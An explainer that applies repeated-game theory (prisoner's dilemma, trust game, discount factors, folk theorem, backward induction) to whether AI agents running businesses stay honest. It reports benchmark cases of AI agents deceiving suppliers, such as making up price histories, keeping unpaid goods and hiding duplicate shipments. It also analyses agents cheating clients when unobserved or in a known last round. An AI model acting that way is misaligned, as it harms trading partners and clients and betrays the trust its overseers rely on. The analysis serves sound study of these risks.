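# When Defection Stops Paying for AI Agents with Long Horizons and Memory

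## What a repeated game is and what it can say about honesty

A repeated game is a mathematical model in which the same parties face the same choice many times and can base each decision on what happened before. It comes from game theory, which studies decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Economists use repeated games to explain why traders keep promises that no court would enforce. Researchers now also apply them to AI agents, which are systems that use a large language model to take many steps towards a goal, such as running a shop.

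Suppose a small chain of cafés hires such an agent to order its stock every week. An outside firm supplies the agent and has set it to earn the firm as much as it can. In any week, the agent could report a higher price than it paid and keep the difference. The most obvious reason not to cheat is that an owner who finds out will stop using the agent, and the firm will lose its fee for every later week. Repeated-game theory gives the conditions under which that loss is large enough to deter cheating, and the owner can check them.

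Agents already do work of this kind. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had Claude run a small vending business in its office. In Andon Labs' *Make me a Million-Bench*, AI agents think up their own businesses and compete to make the most real-world profit. Simulations show more about how such agents treat the people they trade with. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), three new models each had $500, a vending machine and one simulated year to make as much money as they could. None of them colluded, but all three deceived suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 made up price histories and misled suppliers about terms they had already agreed, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 had a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. An earlier model, Claude Opus 5, treated customers no better, paying out $8.54 in refunds across six competitive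 runs, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*.

A year of trading did not keep these agents honest. The theory does not predict that it would, because a long relationship deters cheating only if the cheated party finds out, remembers and can trade with someone else.

### A single encounter between two agents

Game theorists call a single encounter the stage game. Here it is one week's trade between the cafés' agent, which is the buyer, and the supplier's AI agent. The buyer's agent can pay in full or withhold payment, and the supplier's agent can ship the promised goods or worse ones. Each has to choose before it sees what the other has done. Cooperation means keeping the promise. Defection means gaining at the partner's expense, such as by lying, breaking a promise or withholding payment. The table lists the buyer's payoff first.

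| | Supplier's agent cooperates | Supplier's agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer's agent cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Buyer's agent defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The buyer's agent earns one point more by defecting, whatever the supplier's agent does. It gets 3 instead of 2 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. The supplier's agent faces the same payoffs, so both defect and get 1 each, although they would have earned 2 each if both had cooperated.

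This is the prisoner's dilemma. Its four payoffs are written with standard letters: T, the temptation to defect on a cooperator (here 3), R, the reward for mutual cooperation (2), P, the punishment for mutual defection (1), and S, the "sucker's" payoff for cooperating with a defector (0). Any game in which T > R > P > S has the same structure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out that the argument for defecting requires only that each player know its own payoffs, so understanding each other better would not help the two agents. For repeated play, theorists usually add that R must be at least the average of T and S. Here R is 2 and that average is 1.5, so two agents cannot do better than steady cooperation by taking turns exploiting each other.

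In a single encounter, language models mostly play as the theory says a self-interested player should. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used exactly these payoffs, along with three similar games, and told six language-model players from 2024 and 2025 to maximise their own points. The recent ones almost always defected, whether or not they reasoned step by step before answering. Only the oldest, GPT-4o, cooperated about half the time in most of the games. The result shows that the models could recognise the choice that scored the most points and would take it when told to, but it leaves open how they behave without that instruction.

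### The trust game, where only the agent can cheat

In the game between the agent and the café owner, only the agent is tempted to cheat. Each week the owner either does the ordering alone or hands it over to the agent. If the owner does it alone, each gets 1. If the owner hands it over and the agent is honest, each gets 2. If the agent cheats, it gets 3 and the owner gets 0. Economists call this a trust game, and *The Trust Paradox* (James, 2001) analyses it as a one-sided variation of the prisoner's dilemma.

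The trust game also ends badly when it is played for a single week. Once the agent has the work, it prefers the 3 it gets by betraying the owner's trust to the 2 it gets by honoring it. The owner foresees this and keeps the work, because keeping it yields 1 and handing it over would yield 0. David Hume described the same trap in the eighteenth century with two farmers: "Your corn is ripe today; mine will be so tomorrow." Neither farmer helps, because whoever helped today could not count on help tomorrow, and both lose their harvests.

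The trust game models honesty more closely than the prisoner's dilemma does because it separates trusting from deserving trust. The owner trusts the agent by handing over the work, and the agent's conduct afterwards shows whether it deserved that trust. The owner gains nothing by betraying an honest agent, so the analysis can focus on the agent's temptations. *Kreps (1990)* (2016), a summary of an essay by the economist David Kreps on corporate culture, describes a buyer and a seller in the same position, who play an endlessly repeated one-sided prisoner's dilemma.

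With these numbers, the agent's payoffs are the same in both games, so one calculation covers both. The agent earns 2 a week for as long as the relationship lasts and it stays honest. If it cheats, it earns 3 once and then 1 a week, because the supplier's agent now defects too in one game and the owner has taken the work back in the other.

### How much next week counts

To compare a payoff of 3 now with a stream of smaller payoffs later, the agent has to decide how much later payoffs count. Game theorists do this with a discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1. A payoff in the next round is multiplied by δ, one two rounds away by δ², and so on. The value of a whole relationship is the sum u₀ + δu₁ + δ²u₂ + …, where u₀ is this week's payoff and u₁ is next week's.

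Two quite different things go into δ. Patience is how much the agent would care about next week's payoff if it were certain to arrive. The other ingredient is the chance that there is a next week at all, since the cafés may close or change supplier. Multiplying them gives the discount factor:

δ = patience × chance of another round

A δ of 0.95 could describe a perfectly patient agent with a 95% chance of working with the same client next week, or an agent with patience 0.99 and a 96% chance. A steady payoff of 1 a week is then worth 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20, and a steady 2 is worth 40. A payoff a year away counts for about 7% of the same payoff today. The textbook chapter *Repeated Games* explains that if δ reflects only the chance of another round, 1/(1 − δ) is also the expected length of the relationship, which is 20 weeks for δ = 0.95.

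The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy links the chance of meeting again to people being more courteous in a village than in a metropolis, and to customers tipping better in restaurants near home. Mathematically, only the product of this chance and the player's patience matters. When judging an AI agent, it still helps to assess the two separately, because different people control them. A client can raise the chance of further dealings by lengthening the contract, but the agent's patience depends on its training and instructions. An agent told to maximise this month's takings may give next month no weight, however likely the contract is to continue.

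### Strategies and equilibrium

Repetition changes the game because players can base their actions on what has happened before. A history is the record of everything both players have done so far. A strategy is a complete plan that gives an action, or the odds of each action, for every possible history. Two rounds of the prisoner's dilemma can unfold in 16 ways, and ten rounds in more than a million. *Repeated Games* treats a plan as invalid if it leaves out even one history. This matters because players are deterred from cheating by what their partner would do in response, so a plan has to include that response even if nobody ever cheats.

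Three strategies are enough for most purposes. A player using grim trigger cooperates until the partner defects, then defects in every later round. A player using tit for tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. The third strategy is to defect in every round.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by departing alone. In 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation had two colleagues play the prisoner's dilemma a hundred times, and the colleagues did not defect in every round. The mathematician John Nash, for whom the equilibrium is named, sent comments on a draft of their report. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he distinguished games with a fixed number of rounds from games in which another round is always possible, described the strategy now called grim trigger, and observed that it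 is an equilibrium in the second kind of game.

Nash's test checks a plan only along the path that play actually takes, so an equilibrium can depend on a threat that nobody would carry out. Suppose two agents both play tit for tat with δ = 0.95, and the supplier's agent defects once. If the buyer's agent retaliates as planned, the two alternate defections, and the buyer's agent receives 3, 0, 3, 0 and so on, worth about 31. If it forgives the defection, cooperation resumes and it receives 2 every week, worth 40. It does better to forgive, so its threat to retaliate was never quite believable.

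An equilibrium is subgame-perfect if no player could gain by changing strategy alone after any possible history, including those that nobody expects. Grim trigger meets this stricter test when δ is high enough. Once the partner is certain to defect forever, defecting yields 1 and cooperating yields 0, so the punishing player has no reason to cooperate again.

Always defecting also meets the test, at every δ, because a player whose partner will defect whatever happens has no future cooperation to protect. Tewolde and colleagues prove that repetition can sustain cooperation when another round is likely enough, but they note that their theorem does not exclude bad equilibria, including the one in which everybody defects throughout. The folk theorem, the general result behind theirs, allows a very wide range of outcomes between sufficiently patient players. Repetition therefore makes honesty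 possible, but whether the agents end up honest depends on other facts.

### Agents, clients and developers

The same agent may stand in three relationships at once, and an argument that works for one of them can fail for another.

When two agents deal with each other, as the cafés' and the supplier's do, each can gain by defecting, so the prisoner's dilemma fits. Most experiments with language models study this case. Cooperation here means only that the two agents serve each other's interests, so two agents that agree to keep prices high are cooperating, though at other people's expense.

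The trust game fits the relationship between an agent and its client. The behavioural economist Iris Bohnet has studied such games with about a thousand people around the world. In Harvard Magazine's *Games of Trust and Betrayal*, she describes the relationships behind them, in which someone acts on your behalf but has incentives that don't fully match yours and information you lack. The café owner is in this position because the owner sees only the price the agent reports, not what it actually paid the supplier.

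The agent's relationship with its developer, who trains it, tests it and decides whether to keep it in service, is a harder case. It partly resembles a trust game, since the developer can grant more or less freedom and the agent can report truthfully on what it did or conceal something. But the developer can also retrain the agent between rounds, and the retrained agent that bears the punishment is not quite the one that defected. The payoffs are also hard to specify. A firm loses fees when a client leaves, but what an agent loses when its developer alters or withdraws it depends on what, if anything, the agent is trying to achieve beyond its current task. Results from agents that trade with each other do not apply here without further argument.

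### Honesty that depends on incentives

An agent may be honest because it benefits from honesty, or regardless of whether it benefits. Repeated-game theory concerns only the first kind of honesty. It gives the conditions under which an opportunist, a player that is honest only while it benefits, behaves well.

*CoopEval* gives a clear example of cooperation that depends on incentives, in this case the prospect of future rounds. Players that defected in single encounters cooperated much more when they played the same partner repeatedly, with an 80% chance of another round each time. On a scale from 0, where everyone defects, to 1, where everyone cooperates, their average payoff rose from 0.07 to 0.59. Tewolde and colleagues had GPT-5.2, one of the six players, classify the players' written reasons, and self-interest was among the most common reasons for cooperating.

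Game theorists represent an unconditionally honest agent as a commitment type, a player who always acts in one fixed way. Payoffs are supposed to include everything a player cares about, but subtracting a penalty for lying doesn't make an agent unconditionally honest, because a large enough gain would outweigh the penalty. Suppose the cafés' agent counts a lie as a loss of 2 points. Cheating is then worth 3 − 2 = 1 and honesty is worth 2, so the agent behaves well even in a single week. But if the temptation grew to 5, cheating would be worth 3 and the agent would cheat.

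An agent that is honest because honesty pays can look the same for years as one that values honesty. They behave differently when the incentive disappears, for instance in the last week of a contract or in a transaction that nobody will ever audit. James finds a paradox in relying on incentives for trust. Trusting someone means being open to exploitation, but if incentives guarantee good conduct, exploitation is no longer possible. A café owner may not mind, because an argument from incentives is useful without knowing what the agent values, as long as the incentives are in place.

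The argument requires that the agent respond to incentives, and language models may not do so reliably. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026), which proposes penalties for AI sellers in online marketplaces, describes these sellers as sensitive to the wording of their prompts, unlike the rational players of the theory. A penalty calculated to deter a perfectly rational, self-interested player might therefore not deter an AI seller.

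Judging whether repeated dealings will keep a particular agent honest takes nine checks, in this order:

1. Calculate whether one defection pays, by setting the immediate gain against everything the agent would lose afterwards.
2. Check how long the relationship will last and whether the agent knows when it ends, because nothing that happens later can deter cheating in a known last round.
3. Check how likely the other side is to detect a defection, and how often it would see one where there was none.
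4. Check what the other side remembers, and whether future partners learn of it too.
5. Check that the record stays attached to the agent, which might otherwise drop a bad name and return under a new one.
6. Judge what a good record proves, given that an opportunist can build the same record as an agent that is always honest.
7. Check that the threatened punishment is one the other side would really carry out, and that the agent cannot escape it.
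8. Check which of the many possible equilibria the agents reach, and whether outsiders pay for it.
9. Test the agent itself before relying on the argument, in conditions where cheating would pay as well as in those where it would not.

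## Calculate whether one defection pays

Cheating gains the agent something this week and costs it something in every later week. The first check is to compare the two.

Suppose the owner of the cafés follows grim trigger, so that after one overcharge the agent never gets the work back. An honest agent receives R every week, which is worth R/(1 − δ) in total. An agent that cheats receives T once and P in every later week, which is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Honesty is at least as good when

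R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ)

Rearranging puts the immediate gain on the left and the later loss on the right:

T − R ≤ δ(R − P)/(1 − δ)

The agent gains T − R once. From next week on it loses R − P every week, and the factor δ/(1 − δ) adds up those weeks at their discounted value. Solving for δ gives the lowest discount factor at which cheating stops paying:

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

In the running example, the threshold is (3 − 2)/(3 − 1) = 1/2, and the agent's δ of 0.95 is far above it. The agent would gain 1 by cheating and lose 0.95 × 1/0.05 = 19. In total, honesty is worth 40 and cheating is worth 22.

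Waiting for a later week does not help the agent, because the comparison is the same every week. The formula leaves out S, the payoff of the party the agent cheats. If the agent gains the same amount either way, an overcharge that ruins the cafés is as tempting as one that barely hurts them, so the owner has to judge the possible damage separately.

All of this assumes that the owner notices the overcharge at once, remembers it and carries out the threat.

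### Shorter punishments

Few clients would refuse to deal with a supplier forever over one bad week. Suppose instead that after a defection both agents defect for n weeks and then go back to cooperating. The cheat still gains T − R, but it now loses R − P in only n weeks, so the condition becomes

T − R ≤ (R − P)(δ + δ² + … + δⁿ)

In the running example both differences equal 1, so the condition becomes 1 ≤ δ + δ² + … + δⁿ. One week of punishment never satisfies this, because the agent gains 1 now and loses slightly less than 1 next week. Two weeks are enough if δ is at least 0.618. *Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, a set of course notes with the same four payoffs, gives a threshold of 0.544 for three weeks.

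| Weeks of punishment | Lowest δ that deters | Loss at δ = 0.95, against a gain of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.618 | 1.85 |
| 3 | 0.544 | 2.71 |
| 10 | just over 0.5 | 7.62 |
| Endless | 0.5 | 19 |

Lengthening the punishment from three weeks to ten hardly lowers the threshold, since an agent with a δ near 1/2 gives almost no weight to week ten. The same change nearly triples the loss for a patient agent. A client that deals with patient agents can therefore use fairly short punishments, which do less harm if it punishes an agent by mistake.

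A one-week punishment fails because of the particular payoffs used here. *Microeconomic Theory II* (Osborne, 2018) uses payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. With those, a defector gains 1 in the week it defects and loses 2 in each week of punishment, so one week of punishment is enough once δ reaches 1/2.

Tit for tat also retaliates for only one week, yet in the running example it deters defection from δ = 1/2 upwards. This is consistent with the table because the defector gets less while restoring cooperation. In the one-week punishment above, both agents defect and each gets 1. Against tit for tat, the defector must cooperate in a week when its partner defects, and it gets 0. It gains 1 this week and loses 2 next week, so defecting doesn't pay if 2δ ≥ 1. In general this condition is δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − S), so S does matter here. The defector does no better by defecting forever, because its partner then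 defects forever too, as under grim trigger.

At δ = 0.95, however, tit for tat's threat to retaliate is not believable, because the injured player does better by forgiving. *Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* finds that tit for tat is subgame-perfect only if δ is exactly 1/2.

### Why one deviation at a time is enough

An agent with a long horizon could cheat in many other ways, such as overcharging every third week, or behaving well for a year and then skimming for a month. The one-shot deviation principle makes it unnecessary to examine each plan, because a set of strategies is subgame-perfect exactly when no player can gain, after any history, by changing one action and then returning to its strategy.

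The rest of the strategy stays fixed, so the agent's later actions can change. Under grim trigger, an agent that defects once keeps defecting, because the strategy prescribes defecting after any defection.

The proof relies on discounting. Suppose a plan with many deviations from honesty beats honesty by a tenth of a point. At δ = 0.95, the agent's actions more than 200 weeks from now can change its total by at most about 0.002 points. The agent can therefore drop every deviation after that date and still come out ahead, which leaves a plan with a last deviation. If that last deviation gains something by itself, it is a profitable single deviation. If it gains nothing, the agent can drop it without lowering its total and check the one before. Because the plan as a whole gains, this search must end at a deviation that gains by itself. So if no single deviation raises the total, no plan with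 many deviations does either.

For grim trigger, that leaves two situations to check. If nobody has defected yet, the comparison above applies, and the agent stays honest when δ ≥ 1/2. If somebody has defected, the partner will defect forever, so the agent defects too.

*Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* points out a flaw in the usual wording of grim trigger, in which a player reacts only to its partner's defections. Under that wording, a player that has just cheated is supposed to cooperate in the next round while its partner punishes it, even though it would do better to defect. The flaw is fixed if both players defect forever after either one defects, and the threshold stays at 1/2.

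### The folk theorem

The threshold formula tests only one outcome, steady cooperation, while the folk theorem describes all the outcomes that patient players could sustain. It got its name because game theorists knew an early version in the 1950s, before anyone had published it.

The theorem uses average payoffs, which are the total value of a relationship multiplied by 1 − δ. A total of 40 at δ = 0.95 becomes an average of 2 a week. A combination of average payoffs is feasible if the players can produce it by mixing the outcomes of the stage game. In the running example, the feasible pairs fill a four-sided area with corners at (2, 2), (3, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 3). Two agents can average 2 each, or 2.5 and 1, but they cannot both average 3.

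The other quantity needed is the minmax payoff, the lowest payoff the others can force on a player who responds as well as it can. The buyer's agent's best reply earns it 3 if the supplier's agent cooperates and 1 if the supplier's agent defects, so its minmax payoff is the smaller number, 1. No equilibrium can give it less than 1 on average, whatever the value of δ, because it can guarantee itself at least 1 by defecting every week.

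Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, proved a version of the folk theorem that uses only simple threats. If the players are patient enough, they can sustain any feasible outcome in a subgame-perfect equilibrium, provided it gives every player more than some Nash equilibrium of the stage game would.

The proof generalises grim trigger. The players follow the agreed actions until somebody departs from them, and then play the stage-game equilibrium forever. The threat is believable because nobody gains by departing alone from an equilibrium. It deters because, as δ approaches 1, the lost future outweighs any gain that a player could make in one round. *Repeated Games* calculates how patient each player must be:

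δ ≥ (best deviation payoff − agreed payoff)/(best deviation payoff − equilibrium payoff)

The player with the highest threshold determines how patient they all need to be. With payoffs of 3, 2 and 1, the formula gives 1/2 again.

*The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) uses the minmax payoff in place of the stage-game equilibrium payoff, and shows that patient players can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each of them more than its minmax payoff. This changes nothing in the prisoner's dilemma, where both payoffs are 1. In some other games, the other players can push a player well below its payoff in any stage-game equilibrium, so they can threaten harsher punishments and sustain more outcomes.

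Harsh punishments can also hurt the punisher. In one of Fudenberg and Maskin's examples, the punished player gets 0 per round and the punisher gets −2. Players could threaten a reluctant punisher with a longer punishment, and whoever must carry out that punishment with an even longer one. But with discounting, these escalating threats stop working because rounds in the distant future count for too little.

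For two players, Fudenberg and Maskin solve the problem by having both punish at once. After a defection, each holds the other to its minmax payoff for a fixed number of rounds, and then both return to the agreed actions. If either deviates during the punishment, it starts over. The punishment must be long enough to cancel the gain from defecting, but short enough that a player who completes it still averages more than its minmax payoff over the punishment and the cooperation that follows. A player who refuses to take part gets at most its minmax payoff in that round and delays the return to cooperation. When δ is close enough to 1, some punishment length always meets both conditions.

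With three or more players, it may be impossible for every player to keep every other player's payoff as low as possible at the same time. Fudenberg and Maskin instead have the others punish the defector and then give each punisher slightly more than it would otherwise have received. To make these rewards possible, they assume full dimensionality, meaning that the set of feasible payoffs has as many dimensions as there are players. With three players, for example, the payoffs must fill a solid region, not just a surface or a line.

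They also show that the theorem can fail without such a condition. In their counterexample, three players always receive identical payoffs. Any two could hold the third to 0, but for every δ below 1, each player averages at least 1/4 in every subgame-perfect equilibrium.

Abreu, Dutta and Smith (1994), in *The Folk Theorem for Repeated Games*, found a weaker condition that is enough: no two players may have equivalent payoffs, meaning payoffs that become identical after a change of unit and zero point. The condition is needed because a punisher who shirks must itself face a threat. If its payoffs are equivalent to the defector's, then it is at its lowest payoff whenever the defector is, so there is no worse outcome to threaten it with.

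AI agents could easily violate this condition. Suppose one firm supplied both the cafés' ordering agent and the agent that audits it, and each agent counted the firm's total income as its own payoff. Any punishment that cost the ordering agent money would then cost the auditor the same amount.

The 1986 theorem shows that some δ below 1 is high enough but gives no general figure. *Nash and Perfect Equilibria of Discounted Repeated Games* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1990) shows how to compute a δ above which requiring threats to be believable no longer rules out any payoffs.

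### The worst credible punishment

If a punishment fails to deter, a different one might work. *On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting* (Abreu, 1988) shows that, with discounting, it is enough to check one punishment for each player, switching to the subgame-perfect equilibrium that gives that player its lowest payoff. If that threat does not deter the player, no other credible threat will.

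A complete plan for n players therefore needs only n + 1 paths of play: the agreed path and one punishment for each player. A player's punishment is the same whatever that player did. If the player deviates from it partway through, the others restart it.

In the running example, endless mutual defection is the worst equilibrium for the agent, because it gives the agent 1 a week, which the agent can always secure anyway. Grim trigger already uses this harshest believable threat, so no other scheme can sustain cooperation when δ is below 1/2. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) give a prisoner's dilemma with the same threshold and note that, below it, the only equilibrium is to defect every round. An owner whose agent has a δ below the threshold has to change the payoffs or raise δ, for instance by offering a longer contract.

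Other games allow threats harsher than a return to the stage-game equilibrium. *A note on Abreu (1986)* (2005) summarises Abreu's earlier work on collusion, in which he argued that the severity of credible punishments determines how much collusion players can sustain. Two-phase punishments are central to that work. They start with a harsh phase and end with a return to cooperation, which gives players a reason to carry out the harsh phase.

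### Estimating the payoffs and the discount factor

The owner can measure the agent's payoffs in dollars and leave out fixed costs. As Osborne explains, adding a constant to all of a player's payoffs, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, does not change its preferences in the repeated game. But the relative gaps between payoffs matter, as well as their order. When Osborne raises T from 4 to 7 and leaves the other payoffs at 3, 1 and 0, the order stays the same, but two patient players would now rather take turns exploiting each other, for an average of 3.5, than cooperate steadily for 3.

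Cheating has no net benefit if the ratio of the gain from cheating to the weekly loss afterwards, (T − R)/(R − P), is at most δ/(1 − δ). At δ = 0.95, this limit is 19.

The cafés' agent tries to earn its firm as much as it can, so the payoffs should be measured in the firm's income. Suppose R, the firm's weekly income from the cafés after running costs, is $50. The owner should base T on the best opportunity to cheat that the agent is likely to get, because the agent can choose which week to cheat. If it could pad a large holiday order by $200, T is $50 + $200 = $250. P is what the firm would earn with the agent after losing the cafés. If that is $20 a week, getting caught loses the firm $30 a week, which is worth 19 × $30 = $570 at δ = 0.95. That is more than the $200 gained by cheating, so cheating does not pay.

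P is probably the easiest of the three to get wrong, because it depends on the firm's other business, which the owner cannot see. If the firm could place the agent with another client for $45 a week, it would lose only $5 a week. That future loss would be worth $95, and padding the order would pay.

To calculate δ, the owner can estimate the chance of another round from how often similar clients leave. Patience is easy to estimate if the agent values money as a firm does. *Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* gives it as 1/(1 + r), where r is the interest rate per round. At 10% a year, patience is about 0.998 for a weekly round, so nearly all the discounting comes from the chance that the relationship ends.

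However, the agent may not weigh the future as its firm would, and experiments have produced conflicting results on whether language models respond to δ at all. Tewolde and colleagues found that when players kept meeting the same partner, changing the chance of another round made no difference to how much they cooperated. But *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) found that most models cooperated more at higher discount factors, especially those built for step-by-step reasoning. It tested factors of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.99 in a donation game, in which a player decides whether to give up some of its own payoff to benefit another player.

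The two findings may be compatible. The theory predicts that cooperation begins at a threshold rather than rising steadily with δ, so a rational player that cooperates at 0.8 has no reason to cooperate more at 0.95. But a player that ignores δ would also keep cooperating below the threshold, and this calculation would not explain why it was honest or dishonest. The theory does not explain another result from Tewolde and colleagues, who found that reputation sustained cooperation better when another round was less likely.

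How an agent reasons can matter as much as the δ written into its instructions. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) distinguishes agents that predict only the partner's next move from agents that infer the partner's strategy and compare whole plans. The first kind picks the best reply for the current round, so it behaves as if δ were 0 and should generally fail to sustain cooperation that depends on later payoffs. Kang tested one model, Qwen 3.5-27B, under three decision procedures in five repeated games, and the results matched this prediction. An owner therefore cannot tell an agent's δ from its contract or the name of its model.

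### How much error the answer can bear

In the running example the margin is wide. The table changes one estimate at a time and leaves the other three as they were.

| Quantity | Estimate | Cheating pays if the true value is |
|---|---|---|
| T | 3 | above 21 |
| R | 2 | below 1.1 |
| P | 1 | above 1.95 |
| δ | 0.95 | below 0.5 |

Small errors in δ matter most when δ is high. The factor δ/(1 − δ) is 9 at 0.90, 19 at 0.95 and 99 at 0.99, so an owner who mistakes a δ of 0.90 for 0.95 roughly doubles the apparent loss from cheating. The mistake is harmless when the temptation is 1, as here, but would matter if it were 12.

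Errors can also combine. Suppose T is really 6, R is 1.75, P is 1.5 and δ is 0.9. Any one of these changes alone would leave honesty much better than cheating. Together they raise the gain from cheating to 4.25 and cut the future loss to 9 × 0.25 = 2.25, so the agent cheats. The owner should repeat the calculation with all four estimates at the pessimistic ends of their ranges, and rely on the threat of lost business only if honesty is still the better choice.

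## Check how long the relationship will last and whether the agent knows when it ends

Weighing the gain from one overcharge against the weeks of lost business assumes that the relationship is equally likely to continue after every week, which isn't true of many contracts. Suppose the cafés hire the agent for exactly 52 weeks and the agent knows the end date. In the last week, overcharging can't lose it any future business, and in theory this can remove its reason to be honest from the first week onwards.

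### Reasoning back from the last week

In week 52 the agent can earn 2 points by being honest or 3 by cheating, and the owner has no later week in which to punish it, so it cheats. An owner who foresees this does the ordering alone in week 52, whatever happened before. Being honest in week 51 therefore cannot earn the agent any more work, so it would cheat then too, and the owner also keeps the work that week. The same reasoning applies to week 50, then week 49, and back to week 1. The owner never hands over the work, and each side gets 52 points over the year (ignoring discounting) when both could have had 104.

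Game theorists call this backward induction. Reinhard Selten published the best-known example in 1978, and *The Chain-Store Paradox Revisited* (Trockel, 1986) describes it. A chain has a shop in each of 20 towns. Each town has one potential competitor, and the competitors decide in turn whether to open a shop, knowing what happened in the earlier towns. If a competitor stays out, the chain earns 5 in that town and the competitor earns 1. If it enters, the chain can accept it, and each earns 2, or start a price war, and each earns 0.

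In the twentieth town, a price war would cost the chain 2 and deter nobody, so the chain would accept a competitor there. The competitor expects this and enters. A price war in the nineteenth town would therefore not keep the twentieth competitor out, so the chain accepts the nineteenth as well. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, back to the first, so all 20 competitors enter and the chain earns 40.

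Selten called this a paradox because a chain that fought early would probably do better. In Trockel's example, the chain fights the first seven entrants and earns nothing from them. If that keeps the next nine competitors out, it has earned 45 by the sixteenth town, already more than 40. Selten expected well-informed people to ignore the induction argument. The argument also holds only if every player is sure of the others' payoffs, and a small doubt about them can make a reputation worth building until close to the end.

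Keeping the exact end date secret does not remove the problem if the agent knows the latest possible date. Suppose the owner says only that the contract will end between week 40 and week 52. If the contract reaches week 52, the agent knows that week is the last, so it cheats. Being honest in week 51 therefore brings no later benefit, so the agent cheats then too, and the same reasoning carries back through the earlier weeks. If the contract instead has a 5% chance of ending after every week, with no upper limit, there is no known last week from which this reasoning can start.

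### Fixed endings that leave room for cooperation

Cooperation breaks down in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a known last round because the game has only one equilibrium when played once. If the game played each round has a better and a worse equilibrium, players can reward good conduct by ending on the better one and threaten to end on the worse one otherwise.

Suppose the buyer's and the supplier's agents can also refuse to trade in any week, which leaves both with 0. If one refuses, the other gains nothing by offering to trade, so mutual refusal is an equilibrium of the single week, as is mutual defection, which gives each agent 1. The agents can now plan to cooperate for 50 weeks and defect in weeks 51 and 52, but to stop trading if either defects sooner. An agent that defects in week 50 gains 1 that week and then loses 1 in each of the last two weeks. At δ = 0.95, those losses are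 worth 1.85 in week 50, so defecting leaves the agent worse off. The threat to stop trading is believable because mutual refusal is an equilibrium in every week.

Benoit and Krishna (1985), in *Finitely Repeated Games*, proved the general result, a folk theorem for games with a fixed end. Under weak conditions, a long enough game has subgame-perfect equilibria whose average payoffs come close to any feasible combination that gives each player at least its minmax payoff. Smith (1995), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for the Perfect Finite Horizon Folk Theorem*, explains that the final threat has to cover only a fixed number of rounds, however long the game is. Those rounds affect the average less as the game gets longer, and the punishments used in endless games still work far from the end.

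Smith also worked out which games qualify. Each player needs something to lose near the end, but players who lack this at first can gain it through another player's actions. In his three-player example, only player 3 has two different equilibrium payoffs when the game is played once. The threat of the worse payoff can make player 3 take an action it would otherwise avoid, which changes the game for the other two so that player 2 also has something to lose. Player 2's actions can then be used in the same way to influence player 1. Without discounting, this takes at least 5 rounds for player 2 and 19 for player 1.

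A player that no such chain reaches gets its single-game payoff in every equilibrium, whatever the discount factor, for any finite number of rounds. In the prisoner's dilemma, no player has two different equilibrium payoffs, so a known end after a thousand weeks supports no more cooperation than a known end after one. Smith notes that this holds even for equilibria that rest on threats nobody would carry out. The café owner can still use the idea by leaving something at stake after the last order, such as a reference for other clients or a final fee due only after the invoices are checked.

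Cooperation can also survive a fixed end if players accept slightly less than the best possible total, an idea Roy Radner developed in 1980. Without discounting, an agent that is honest for 52 weeks earns 104 points, and the most it could earn by cheating is 105, by waiting until the last week. An agent satisfied with coming within 1% of the best possible total therefore has no reason to cheat. Benoît and Krishna (1998), in *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games*, prove a strong version of Radner's result. But this tolerance offers little protection in the last week, when cheating raises the agent's remaining earnings by half, from 2 to 3.

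Abraham Neyman showed in 1985 that limits on the complexity of strategies can have a similar effect. Suppose a machine with a fixed number of internal states carries out the agent's strategy. To cooperate for 51 weeks and defect in the 52nd, the machine must count the weeks, which takes 52 states. With only 50 states, it must first defect by week 50 if it defects at all, and the two remaining weeks of punishment are enough to deter that. This limit doesn't stop an LLM agent that can read a calendar from waiting until the last week to defect.

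Cooperation can also unravel in a relationship with no fixed end. Benoît and Krishna (1998) give an example in which δ, the chance of another round, starts near 1 and falls towards 1/2 without ever reaching it. The payoffs are T = 5, R = 2, P = 0 and S = −3, so cooperation needs a δ of at least (5 − 2)/(5 − 0) = 0.6. Eventually δ falls below 0.6 and stays there. Cooperation is impossible from then on, and backward induction rules it out in all the earlier rounds, even though no round is certain to be the last. If T is 4, the threshold is exactly 1/2, δ always stays above it, and cooperation can survive if δ falls slowly enough. An AI agent that becomes more likely to be replaced as it ages also has a falling δ, so its owner should estimate how δ will change as well as its current value.

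### People facing known and uncertain endings

People in experiments respond to the ending, but they don't reason all the way back from it. In 2005, the economist Pedro Dal Bó compared random endings with fixed ones. Some participants played prisoner's dilemmas that had a 0, 1/2 or 3/4 chance of continuing after each round. Others played exactly one, two or four rounds, the average lengths those chances produce. People cooperated more when another round was more likely, and more under a random ending than under a fixed one with the same average length. In the last round of the fixed games, they cooperated about as little as people who met only once.

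In 2018, Matthew Embrey, Guillaume Fréchette and Sevgi Yuksel studied how people learn to play games with fixed endings, pooling earlier experiments and adding a new one with games of four and eight rounds. Over many games in a row, participants came to cooperate until a late round and then defect. Among pairs that managed to cooperate, the first defection moved earlier as participants gained experience, so people seem to discover backward induction slowly, one round at a time.

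The slowness protects human partners for a while, but an owner should not expect the same protection from an AI agent. The induction argument is in game theory textbooks, so a capable model has probably read it and doesn't need practice games to discover it.

### What sets an AI agent's discount factor

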